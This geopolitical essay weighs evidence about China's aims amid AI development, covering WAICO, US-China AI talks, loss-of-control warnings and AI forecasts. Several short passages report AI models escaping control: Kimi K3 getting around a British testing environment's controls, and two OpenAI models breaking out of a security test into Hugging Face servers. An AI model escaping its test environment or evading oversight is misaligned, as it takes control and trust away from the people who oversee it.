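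| Poorer countries | A larger say in the rules and help to catch up | Help with data centres, power supply, data and training | AI should benefit all humanity |
| Technology controls | Opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | Wants open-source communities and a free flow of non-sensitive technology | None among its announced aims |

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The United States did not join, and Singapore was still considering an invitation in September. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank started with about twice as many members, including several close American allies.

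WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its announced aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. They do not include inspecting laboratories, settling disputes or penalising members. For now it is a place to meet and a possible source of aid and technical standards.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His presence gave it some of the UN's prestige. But WAICO is in tension with China's insistence that the UN should lead. The UN already has a scientific panel and dialogue on AI, which Beijing could have backed instead of founding a body in Shanghai.

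### Who would gain

The sovereignty clauses would help any government that wants to control what AI tells its citizens. A foreign chatbot that discussed the 1989 killings in Beijing would break Chinese rules, and under the 2023 initiative its maker would have to follow them. The clauses also appeal to elected governments, since a small democracy may worry that foreign companies will ignore its laws or that foreign states will spread large numbers of fake videos during its elections.

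Giving the UN authority over AI would favour countries with broad diplomatic support over those with the most data centres. Laos has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, and China usually votes with the majority there. The Trump administration opposes giving the UN this authority. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

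Poorer countries would gain most from the promised computing power and training, if these arrive. A few developed countries had 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of AI venture capital, according to World Bank figures cited by the party journal *Qiushi* in November 2026. China calls itself a developing country and so counts itself among those left behind, although its best laboratories trail American ones by only months. Chinese companies would benefit too, because a health ministry that builds its systems on a Chinese model is likely to remain a customer.

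Ending technology controls, as China demands, would help China far more than any other country. Chips are the main thing China lacks, whereas Laos couldn't afford to train a leading model even if Washington let it buy unlimited chips. Lifting the controls would shift computing power towards China, and perhaps military power with it. Of the demands in China's proposals, this one would most clearly change the distribution of power, though Beijing can still present it as a return to the status quo before 2022.

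### Warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators addressed the risk of runaway AI well before the American alarms of 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to an AI safety framework of September 2024, which the country's internet regulator supervised. The framework stated that no one could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The expanded version of September 2025 added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

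The framework is guidance and has less force than a law. But it is written largely for Chinese developers and technical standard-setters, who are supposed to act on it, so it is better evidence of what regulators believe than a speech to foreigners. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and users should keep the final decision.

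Xi's statements are the most authoritative but the least detailed. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control". The 2023 initiative already contained that phrase, so his repeating it doesn't show that the leadership has become more worried.

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a government outlet. Chen heads China's main civilian intelligence service, so the essay shows what that service wants the rest of the government to worry about, but it doesn't set national policy. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and "cognitive warfare", then cyber threats, and did not mention human extinction. According to The Straits Times, Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber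 as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. These priorities fit his job and the party's concern with its own survival.

That same month Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development, and the state-run *Global Times* attacked the idea as a Cold War tactic. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, because a simultaneous pause would leave the United States in the lead.

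Some people in China's AI industry think the danger from AI is mainly an American problem for now. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. But in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government testing environment.

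A commentary on the *Qiushi* website in July shows how Chinese writers combine the warning with opposition to slowing down. It discussed an incident in which two OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The commentator, Zhong Yan, wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, and blamed the incident on America's market-led approach to regulation. He also criticised the European Union for holding back innovation with strict regulation, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. A website commentary has little authority, but Zhong's position is close to that of the more authoritative texts.

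### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published a longer essay in its print edition under the name Qing Yuan. The writer warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival.

An intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. The reference to human survival is much harder to read in a milder sense.

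Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The journal's editors are unlikely to print such a claim if they expect the leadership to object. But the essay carries less authority than a speech by Xi, and some readers may take it as only the journal's view. The *Qiushi* website republished the passage on 27 November with the warning intact, so the party had not withdrawn it after the summit.

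The warning about survival takes up one sentence. Much of the essay is about slow negotiations, overlapping institutions and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of imposing repeated rounds of export controls and forming small clubs outside the UN, and argues that this has destroyed the trust governments would need to control military AI or assess risks together.

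Qing Yuan's remedies are mild for a danger of this size. Qing Yuan proposes that governments share tools for detecting risks, draw red lines and let each country choose its own way of regulating. They would start with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and work through the UN and WAICO. The essay does not propose slowing or pausing AI development, capping the computing power used for training, or verifying what laboratories are doing.

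A government that expected an intelligence explosion soon would be unlikely to begin with climate warnings. The leadership may think the danger is distant, or may doubt that Washington would accept anything stronger. Or the editors may have wanted a frightening sentence to add urgency to China's older demands on export controls and the UN. The essay alone is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

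### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Later announcements have rarely appeared in both governments' accounts.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. But according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology issues. The Next Web interpreted Trump's remarks about guardrails as more a procedural signal than a policy.

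Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a firmer result, a channel for handling AI incidents that both governments announced (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two sides had agreed to use the term. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

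The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

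*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces China's official record of the meeting from Xinhua. In its only sentence from Xi on AI, he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the technology's security risks and keep it under human control. In the same record, Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The record does not mention guardrails or a military pledge. Xi's sentence uses "artificial intelligence", the term that the White House had said both sides would replace.

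The omission is a reason to doubt Bessent's account, because Beijing published the nuclear commitment in 2024. It doesn't prove him wrong, since Chinese summit records are brief and officials may have been waiting for an agreed text. Until the governments publish one, "joint guardrails" describes an American hope, or at most an agreement to keep talking.

Both governments kept competing for chips and influence despite the talks. On 16 November, the day the *Qiushi* essay appeared, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls to test the improvement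 in relations. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two countries can cooperate without trust, even though they can't yet agree on AI's most serious risks. Both have reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, wherever the models come from. Such cooperation would be useful but would reveal little about China's wider aims, because even bitter rivals share an interest in stopping terrorists.

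### Common danger, influence or a brake on a rival

One interpretation is that China is a status quo power defending a shared order against a common danger. The 2024 safety framework supports this, since regulators wrote about loss of control when they had little to gain abroad by doing so. The party also has a selfish reason to be sincere, because it wants to control everything important in China, and a machine that nobody controls would threaten it as much as any foreign government. However, China has not offered to accept any limit on its own most capable models, which weakens this interpretation.

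A second interpretation, that China wants to write the rules and win over poorer countries, explains more of the diplomacy. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and China chose to base it in Shanghai and offered aid that would spread Chinese technology. Rolland's picture of a loose hegemony over much of the developing world would also lead us to expect these actions. But few international rules on AI exist for China to overturn, and large states ordinarily try to shape new ones. The United States also pursues its own advantage when it opposes global rules, because it leads in AI and gains from having few restraints.

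The third interpretation, that China is trying to slow the United States down, fits the evidence worst. China's main demand is for chips that would speed up its own laboratories. When the head of one of the most important American AI companies proposed in September that they all slow down, China could easily have supported him, but its state media attacked him instead. China might still hope that UN rules would eventually restrain American companies, but Washington could refuse to join them or ignore them.

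The first two interpretations are compatible, since a government can fear a technology and still want to lead the institutions that govern it. A security-seeking China would have reason to do both, and so would a greedy one.

### Which promises cost anything

| Commitment | Can outsiders check it? | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Yes | Some money, but no freedom to develop AI |
| Computing power and training for poorer countries | Yes, because recipients can count what arrives | Scarce chips, if it delivers on a large scale |
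| Incident channel with Washington | Partly, by whether China uses it | Secrecy about its own failures |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Hardly | Nothing yet |
| Safety rules for Chinese developers | Partly | Some speed and money |
| Keeping AI "under human control" | No, because it is too vague | Nothing |

Computing aid could become a sacrifice for China, because every data centre it equips abroad leaves fewer chips for its own laboratories. But an ambitious government would make that sacrifice to gain influence, so even generous aid would be weak evidence of limited aims.

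The incident channel will provide better evidence of whether China takes AI safety seriously once something goes wrong. China has failed to use such channels before. In February 2023, its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If Beijing promptly reported a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, it would be giving a rival embarrassing and useful information, which a government that saw AI safety only as propaganda would be unlikely to do.

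The military pledge is the hardest to check. A drone that waits for a human order during an exercise may need only a software change to attack without one in a war, and a foreign observer can't see the difference. Neither country has been eager to make even weak promises about military AI, and in February 2026 both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on it at a summit in Spain.

Rules for Chinese developers have more substance, because companies must spend time and money to follow them. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, though China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates. Foreign researchers can also download and test many Chinese models, which is a better check than any of Beijing's promises so far. But companies release these models mainly for commercial reasons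 and can stop, and outsiders learn nothing from them about the systems a laboratory does not release.

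## Whether any evidence could settle the question before transformative AI

A government with hidden ambitions would give up little by making most of the promises China has made on AI. Most other evidence in the debate is similarly weak because it fits one answer only slightly better than the other. A simple calculation shows why observers remain divided after decades of such evidence. Several more tests are due in the next two years, but they will probably not settle the question before AI begins to change the balance of power.

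### The arithmetic of weak evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an optimist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is revisionist and a pessimist thinks the chance is 80 per cent. They agree that some new event is twice as likely if China is revisionist as it is if China is a status quo power. Each should therefore double their odds that China is revisionist. The optimist's odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33 per cent, and the pessimist's rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89 per cent.

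The optimist and the pessimist agree completely about what the event means, but they are still 56 points apart, down from 60. The optimist would have to see five such events to become as sure as the pessimist is after one.

Much of the evidence about China is weaker than that. If each item is only 1.2 times as likely from a revisionist China as from a status quo one, an observer who starts at 50 per cent needs 17 items to become 95 per cent confident that China is revisionist. That confidence requires odds of 19:1, and 16 items bring them only to 18.5:1.

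The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, and many are not. China's patrols and clashes at sea since 2007 partly follow from its shipbuilding decisions in the late 1990s, so an observer who counts every patrol counts those decisions many times. If a single decision explained all 17 items, together they would be little more evidence than one item, and the observer would end at about 55 per cent.

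Statisticians can roughly adjust for partial overlap by treating n measurements that have a correlation of r with one another as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 17 items count as about 2.9 independent ones and move the observer from 50 to 63 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if the observer ignored the overlap. A longer list would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 3.3 independent items, so the observer would never get past 65 per cent.

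The optimist and the pessimist also had an easier task than real observers, who disagree about how likely an event is under each answer. An optimist who thinks a frightened China would be just as likely as an ambitious one to hold a naval exercise has no reason to change their mind when China holds one.

Scholars have no agreed measure that could settle such disagreements. Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?* finds the evidence that China wants to change the status quo inconclusive at best. In a discussion of the book, *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), reviewer J. Patrick Rhamey defends power-transition theory against Chan but concedes that its researchers have not fully worked out how to measure a state's dissatisfaction.

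### Whether a state can prove its aims

One strong signal could change someone's estimate more than a long list of weak ones. An act 20 times as likely from a status quo China as from a revisionist one would lower the pessimist's probability that China is revisionist from 80 per cent to 17 per cent.

Charles Glaser's *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015) proposes a deal that would produce such a signal. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan if China settled its maritime disputes on fair terms and officially accepted the American military role in East Asia. A China with limited aims should find this very attractive, since Taiwan matters far more to it than the reefs, but a China that wanted to push the United States out of Asia would have to endorse the alliances it hoped to end. Glaser argues that this endorsement would be more than empty words because it would hurt China's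 leaders politically at home.

Even so, an ambitious China could accept the deal, gain Taiwan and break its promises ten years later, when it was stronger. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Glaser answers that a China with limited aims would have no reason to break the deal. That is true, but Washington would offer the deal partly because it did not know whether China's aims were limited.

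A Chinese refusal would be hard to interpret too. Glaser thinks it would suggest larger ambitions, but he also says it could reflect inflexibility or overconfidence. Beijing might also refuse because it doubts that the next American president would honour the bargain.

Glaser also considers a bargain in stages, in which the United States might stop selling arms to Taiwan and China might stop using force to advance its maritime claims. Washington could go back to its old policy if China cheated. But small steps are weaker signals, because an ambitious government could also make a small concession to get a large one later.

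The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks that signals of this kind rarely work. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force, and argues that other states can neither see these plans directly nor infer them reliably. He gives several reasons:

- Deep arms cuts would reveal peaceful plans, but states seldom make them, since they could leave a state vulnerable and make it look weak.
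- Great powers need weapons for many missions, so they can't buy only defensive ones to reassure others. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive.
- Joining an institution reveals little, because powerful states can break its rules.
- Past conduct is a good guide only if the leader, the leader's goals and the situation at home and abroad have all stayed the same.

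Rosato adds that knowing whether a state seeks security would not be enough, because such a state might decide that destroying its rivals was the safest course. Peaceful states also have reason to look aggressive, because it can deter attackers. His *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) re-examines well-known cases of supposed trust, such as the rapprochement between Britain and the United States around 1900, and finds that the states involved still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage.

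Rosato's argument is strong against anyone who claims to be certain about China, but governments rarely need certainty. Britain did not fully trust the United States in 1900, but it had enough trust to withdraw most of its forces from the Western Hemisphere, and this turned out well. Evidence that raised American officials' confidence about China's intentions from 50 to 75 per cent would leave them unsure but could still justify a different policy. Rosato therefore goes too far in concluding that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable.

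### Why a rising state gains by waiting

David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, explains why a rising state may prefer to leave its aims unclear. An established power that worries about a rising one can confront it now, which requires large immediate sacrifices, or later, when the rising state may be stronger. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* calls this Edelstein's "now-or-later dilemma". While the rising state's aims remain uncertain, its rivals are tempted to benefit from cooperation now and put off confrontation.

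In *Competition with China and the Future of the Asian International Order*, Edelstein (2019) applies this idea to the decades after the Cold War. Washington was preoccupied with short-term threats elsewhere, while Beijing expected its best days as a great power to come later, so both had reason to cooperate. In his view this changed when China became more assertive in the South China Sea and Americans began to think about the long term.

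The benefit of waiting does not depend on what the rising state wants. On the Page 99 Test blog (2017), Edelstein gives the example of Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister in the 1920s, who reassured other European leaders about German intentions. Edelstein argues that Stresemann's sincerity mattered less than his effect on other powers, which felt able to ease the pressure of the Treaty of Versailles. A later German government with very different aims benefited from that relief.

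A revisionist state has good reason to wait only while it expects to grow stronger relative to its rivals. If Beijing came to believe that American AI would soon put the United States permanently ahead, a patient revisionist would have a strong reason to act before that happened. Continued Chinese restraint would then be much better evidence of limited aims than restraint was in the 1990s.

### How officials judge their adversaries

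Good evidence changes policy only if policymakers pay attention to it. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how leaders and intelligence agencies judged their adversaries in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the Carter and Reagan administrations facing the Soviet Union. If officials reasoned as theorists recommend, they should have relied mainly on the adversary's costly actions or on its military capabilities. She found only mixed support for both ideas.

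She found much stronger support for what she calls selective attention, in which leaders read signals through their own theories, expectations and needs. They sometimes ignored costly signals and gave more weight to vivid personal impressions. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*, she says leaders' own intuition sometimes affects them more than intelligence reports do.

Such impressions can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, thinking Hitler would keep his word. But meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince Reagan, correctly, that Soviet policy was really changing, while many American officials still doubted it.

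Private talks may be more informative than sceptics assume. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-16* discusses Robert Trager's *Diplomacy*, which argues that private messages can reveal intentions even when the sender gives up nothing to send them. For example, a private threat may lead the other government to arm or look for allies, so a bluffing state has a reason not to make one.

If Yarhi-Milo is right, Trump's meetings with Xi in 2026 may affect American policy more than any satellite image of a missile silo. Two officials could also draw opposite conclusions from the same intelligence, as the optimist and the pessimist did.

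### Aims that do not exist yet

Even perfect intelligence about China's leaders could reveal only what they want now. In *What China Will Want*, Legro (2007) objects to the common forecasts that growing power will make China revisionist and that growing trade will make it content. He thinks each extends a single trend in a straight line. In his account, power and trade affect a state's aims through the doctrines its leaders use to justify their actions and authority, and events can discredit those doctrines.

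China's history supports him. In 1965 there was abundant evidence that Beijing wanted to spread revolution, but most of it would not have helped anyone predict Deng's policies fifteen years later. The party now tells citizens that its rule has brought them prosperity and national strength. A long depression or a lost war would make that claim hard to sustain, and any doctrine that replaced it might come with different aims.

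If Legro is right, evidence of China's present aims can still help predict its behavior for some years, since doctrines usually last that long, but not indefinitely. If transformative AI is 20 years away, China's present aims are a poor guide to what it will want by then. If it is two years away, Xi will probably still be in power and his present aims will matter a great deal, but other governments will have very little time to learn what they are.

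### AI forecasts and the political calendar

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

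Their main reason is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

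Other estimates by the same group are more cautious. If the group simply extends the productivity gains that AI developers report, the superhuman researcher arrives in mid-2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the speed in their scenario, *AI 2027*. At that speed, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected some further slowing. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

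| Period | AI forecast | Political events |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely, according to Lifland and colleagues | Chinese military's centenary in August; Party Congress in the autumn |
| First half of 2028 | Same milestone if reported productivity gains continue on trend | Taiwan's election in January; its new president takes office in May |
| Late 2027 to mid-2029 | Jump to superintelligence at the speed measured in February 2026 | American presidential election in November 2028; possible AI or nuclear agreements |

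The forecasts share authors, data and methods, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. A superhuman researcher would not change the balance of power immediately, because a country would still have to turn better research into factories, weapons and trained forces. Governments may therefore have a year or more beyond these dates, but probably not the decades scholars have already spent studying China.

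**The military's 2027 goal.** In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, when the military turns 100. Burns stressed that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. A peaceful 2027 would not show that the alarm was false. After the purges of its senior command, China might hold back because its forces are not ready.

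**The Party Congress** in autumn 2027 will produce the party's most authoritative text. Adding a territory to the list of core interests, or setting a firm deadline for Taiwan, would be evidence of growing ambition. Observers would learn little if the text repeated the usual formulas. Xi will be 74, and if he hands over power, his record will become a weaker guide to Chinese policy, as Rosato's argument implies.

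**Taiwan's next presidential election** may be more revealing. Beijing regards the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has won the last three, as separatist. Xi could easily be patient if the opposition won, since it favours closer ties with the mainland. If the DPP won a fourth in a row and China still did not use more force, this would be better evidence that Beijing can tolerate the present situation.

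### What the strongest tests would show

| Test | Security-seeking China | Greedy China | Weight of the result | Likely by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint when force would be cheap | Holds back unless it fears losing Taiwan for good | Uses force, or waits for an even better chance | Strong if the chance is real | Only if a chance arises |
| Verified limits on AI training | Accepts them if the United States does too | Accepts them while behind, refuses once ahead | Weak now, strong if China leads | Probably not |
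| Arms control | Accepts limits once its deterrent is safe | Offers limits on weapons it needs least | Moderate, depending on the weapons | Small steps at most |
| Attack on Taiwan | Attacks if unification seems to be slipping away | Attacks when it expects to win cheaply | Weak on aims beyond Taiwan | Possible |

China's restraint is stronger evidence of its aims when the opportunity it passed up was more tempting. In another invented example, a security-seeking China has a 97 per cent chance of not attacking Taiwan in 2027, and a greedy China has a 90 per cent chance because its officers are in disarray. An observer who began 50 per cent confident that China seeks security would be only 52 per cent confident after a year without an attack.

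Now suppose that China's forces have recovered and a crisis elsewhere has tied down the American navy. If the chances of restraint are then 90 per cent for a security-seeking China and 40 per cent for a greedy one, a peaceful year would raise the observer's estimate that China is security-seeking from 50 to 69 per cent. Few observations could change the estimate as much. But outsiders would have to know that Beijing also expected the war to do China little harm, and a greedy government might wait if it expected AI to reduce that harm further.

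Governments could agree to cap the computing power used to train any single AI model, and send inspectors to count chips and check records in large data centres. If China were behind, its acceptance would be weak evidence of its motives. A security-seeking China would have good reason to accept if it feared losing a race, but so would a greedy China, because a cap would stop the United States from pulling further ahead while Chinese laboratories caught up. China would also give up nothing by accepting a cap above what it could afford to train anyway.

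If China were in the lead, the same agreement would be a very strong signal, since China would be giving up the chance to dominate. At present, only the United States could send such a signal. A Chinese refusal would not prove much either, because inspectors would learn where China's most valuable computers were, and a government that feared sabotage or attack might keep them out for that reason alone. Negotiators would also have to work quickly, because as algorithms improve, developers can train a dangerous model with fewer chips, which are easier to hide.

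**Arms control.** Glaser's essay in Foreign Affairs points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially gave up missile defences that could have threatened each other's ability to retaliate. If China built its new missiles out of fear, it should welcome a similar deal that limited its warheads in return for limits on American defences. But it might also accept if it wanted the missiles as cover for a conventional war, since a few hundred secure warheads would be enough for that.

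Limits on low-yield regional weapons or landing ships would better distinguish a greedy China from a security-seeking one, because those are the weapons a greedy China would most want to keep. Taiwan undermines this test too, because even a security-seeking China would want to keep its landing ships. Time is also short. Even with decades of experience with inspections, the United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate the New START treaty of 2010 and most of another to bring it into force. China has almost no such experience in nuclear arms control.

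An attack on Taiwan would by itself reveal little about China's other aims, but its circumstances would reveal more. An attack soon after Taiwan declared independence would fit a security-seeking China, and an attack without such a trigger would fit less well. If China also seized nearby Japanese islands and kept them after the war, that would be much stronger evidence of wider ambitions. But by then the United States and Japan would already have had to decide whether to fight.

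None of these tests is both strong and likely to come in time. The best realistic hope is several moderately strong tests whose results do not share a cause. If China showed restraint after an unwelcome election result in Taiwan, promptly reported a failure in one of its AI models and accepted limits on regional missiles, an observer could combine the three results as independent evidence more confidently than 17 reports of patrols.

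### How AI could change China's aims

Observers who wait for better evidence also risk studying Chinese aims that AI is about to change. The Belfer Center lists technological innovation among the developments that lead great powers to revise their intentions. AI could change China's aims in several ways, not all in the same direction.

Success in AI could enlarge China's ambitions. Leaders seldom plan seriously for goals they think impossible, so a government that honestly says it does not want to dominate Asia may never have had to decide whether it would do so if it could. If AI let China disable a neighbour's defences with few casualties, its leaders would face that choice for the first time.

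American success could also make China more revisionist. A leadership that had accepted a limited and shrinking American military lead might not accept an overwhelming and permanent one. Fear could then lead it to try to change the distribution of power, even if it had been fairly content in 2026.

AI might also make the party feel safer at home, by helping officials spot unrest before it spreads. Many of Beijing's harshest policies seem to come from fear for its own rule, so feeling safer might lead it to soften them. But Fravel found that China usually compromised over its land borders when the party felt unsafe, so a party with nothing to fear from its own people might have less need for its neighbours' goodwill.

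AI could also make China's leaders more willing to consider war. China depends on foreign markets and would need large numbers of soldiers to invade Taiwan, and both give the party reason to avoid war. Automated factories and weapons would reduce these constraints. On the other hand, AI could bring so much wealth that China's leaders would see little point in risking it in a war.

Finally, governments might lose control of the technology. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow human intentions. If such systems escaped control, it would matter much less whether China had been a status quo or a revisionist power.

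### Acting without an answer

A Cato Institute event page, *Retrench, Defend, Compete*, observes that the American debate on China policy rests on judgements about China's nature that people rarely state. Stating them can show that a government does not always have to settle the question before it acts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the losses from each policy are as follows:

| Policy | Loss if China seeks security | Loss if China is greedy |
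|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 0 | 100 |
| Pressure | 60 | 20 |
| A mixture of both | 20 | 35 |

A government should weight each loss by how likely it thinks that kind of China is. With these numbers, reassurance is best if the chance that China is greedy is below about 24 per cent, pressure is best if it is above about 73 per cent, and the mixture is best in between. Someone who puts the chance at 35 per cent and someone who puts it at 70 per cent disagree strongly about China, but both should choose the mixture.

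If the optimist's and pessimist's percentages are their probabilities that China is greedy, the event that raised the optimist's to 33 per cent moves them from favouring reassurance to favouring the mixture. The pessimist favoured pressure at 80 per cent and still does at 89. Evidence is therefore most useful to people near a threshold. Real losses are much harder to estimate, and someone who thinks war over Taiwan would be catastrophic will set the thresholds elsewhere.

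In the Belfer Center's *Time for a U.S.-China Grand Bargain* (2015), Glaser recommended that the United States offer China concessions but keep enough forces in Asia to protect its allies and maintain their trust. He advised against giving up the commitment to Taiwan without getting anything in return, though he called it a close decision and thought doing so might have been the best choice before about 2008. He has since written a book that argues for ending the commitment, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Charles L. Glaser's New Book Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025).

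In *Accommodation*, Graefrath (2026) also favours concessions, which he argues work best when the issue is vital to the rival but matters little to the United States, and the rival's aims are probably limited. He thinks Taiwan meets these conditions. His reasoning is sound if China's ambitions stop at the island, but that is disputed, and giving up the island would be very hard to reverse if he were wrong. Pressure can also have irreversible effects. For example, an American attempt to use AI to disable China's nuclear deterrent could start the war it was meant to prevent.

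Governments that remain unsure have good reason to prefer policies that do little harm under either answer, such as protecting AI laboratories from theft. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Better security would prevent a sudden shift in power without threatening anyone. Reliable channels for reporting AI accidents and keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would also help, whatever China's aims.

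Trade can also benefit both sides before either has proved its motives. Foreign Affairs' *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* argues that a deal would give China access to American markets and technology, and help the United States keep its access to Chinese supply chains and avoid an unaffordable war. Some of those exchanges, especially sales of advanced chips, would still shift power, so Washington would have to judge each one by what a greedy China could do with it.

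The United States could combine defences with assurances over Taiwan by helping the island resist an invasion and making clear that it will not support a declaration of independence. China would then have less reason to think that time was running out for unification, and an attack would still bring it heavy losses. This would not remove the basic conflict, but it could make war less likely while other governments learn more about China's aims.

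Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or greatly slow the most advanced AI development, followed by an international agreement. Their main concern is that humans will lose control of AI, but a slower pace would also give governments more time to see how Beijing responds to an election, a new leader or an offer of arms control before the balance of power shifts. If the United States slowed down alone, it would lose some of its lead, so this benefit depends partly on how far behind China is and whether it would slow down too.

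Officials can also write down their expectations before a test, to guard against the selective attention that Yarhi-Milo found. An analyst might record how likely a status quo China and a revisionist China would each be to hold a large exercise after Taiwan's 2028 election, and how much the result should change American policy. If the analyst later treated both an exercise and its absence as proof of the same view, colleagues could point to the record.
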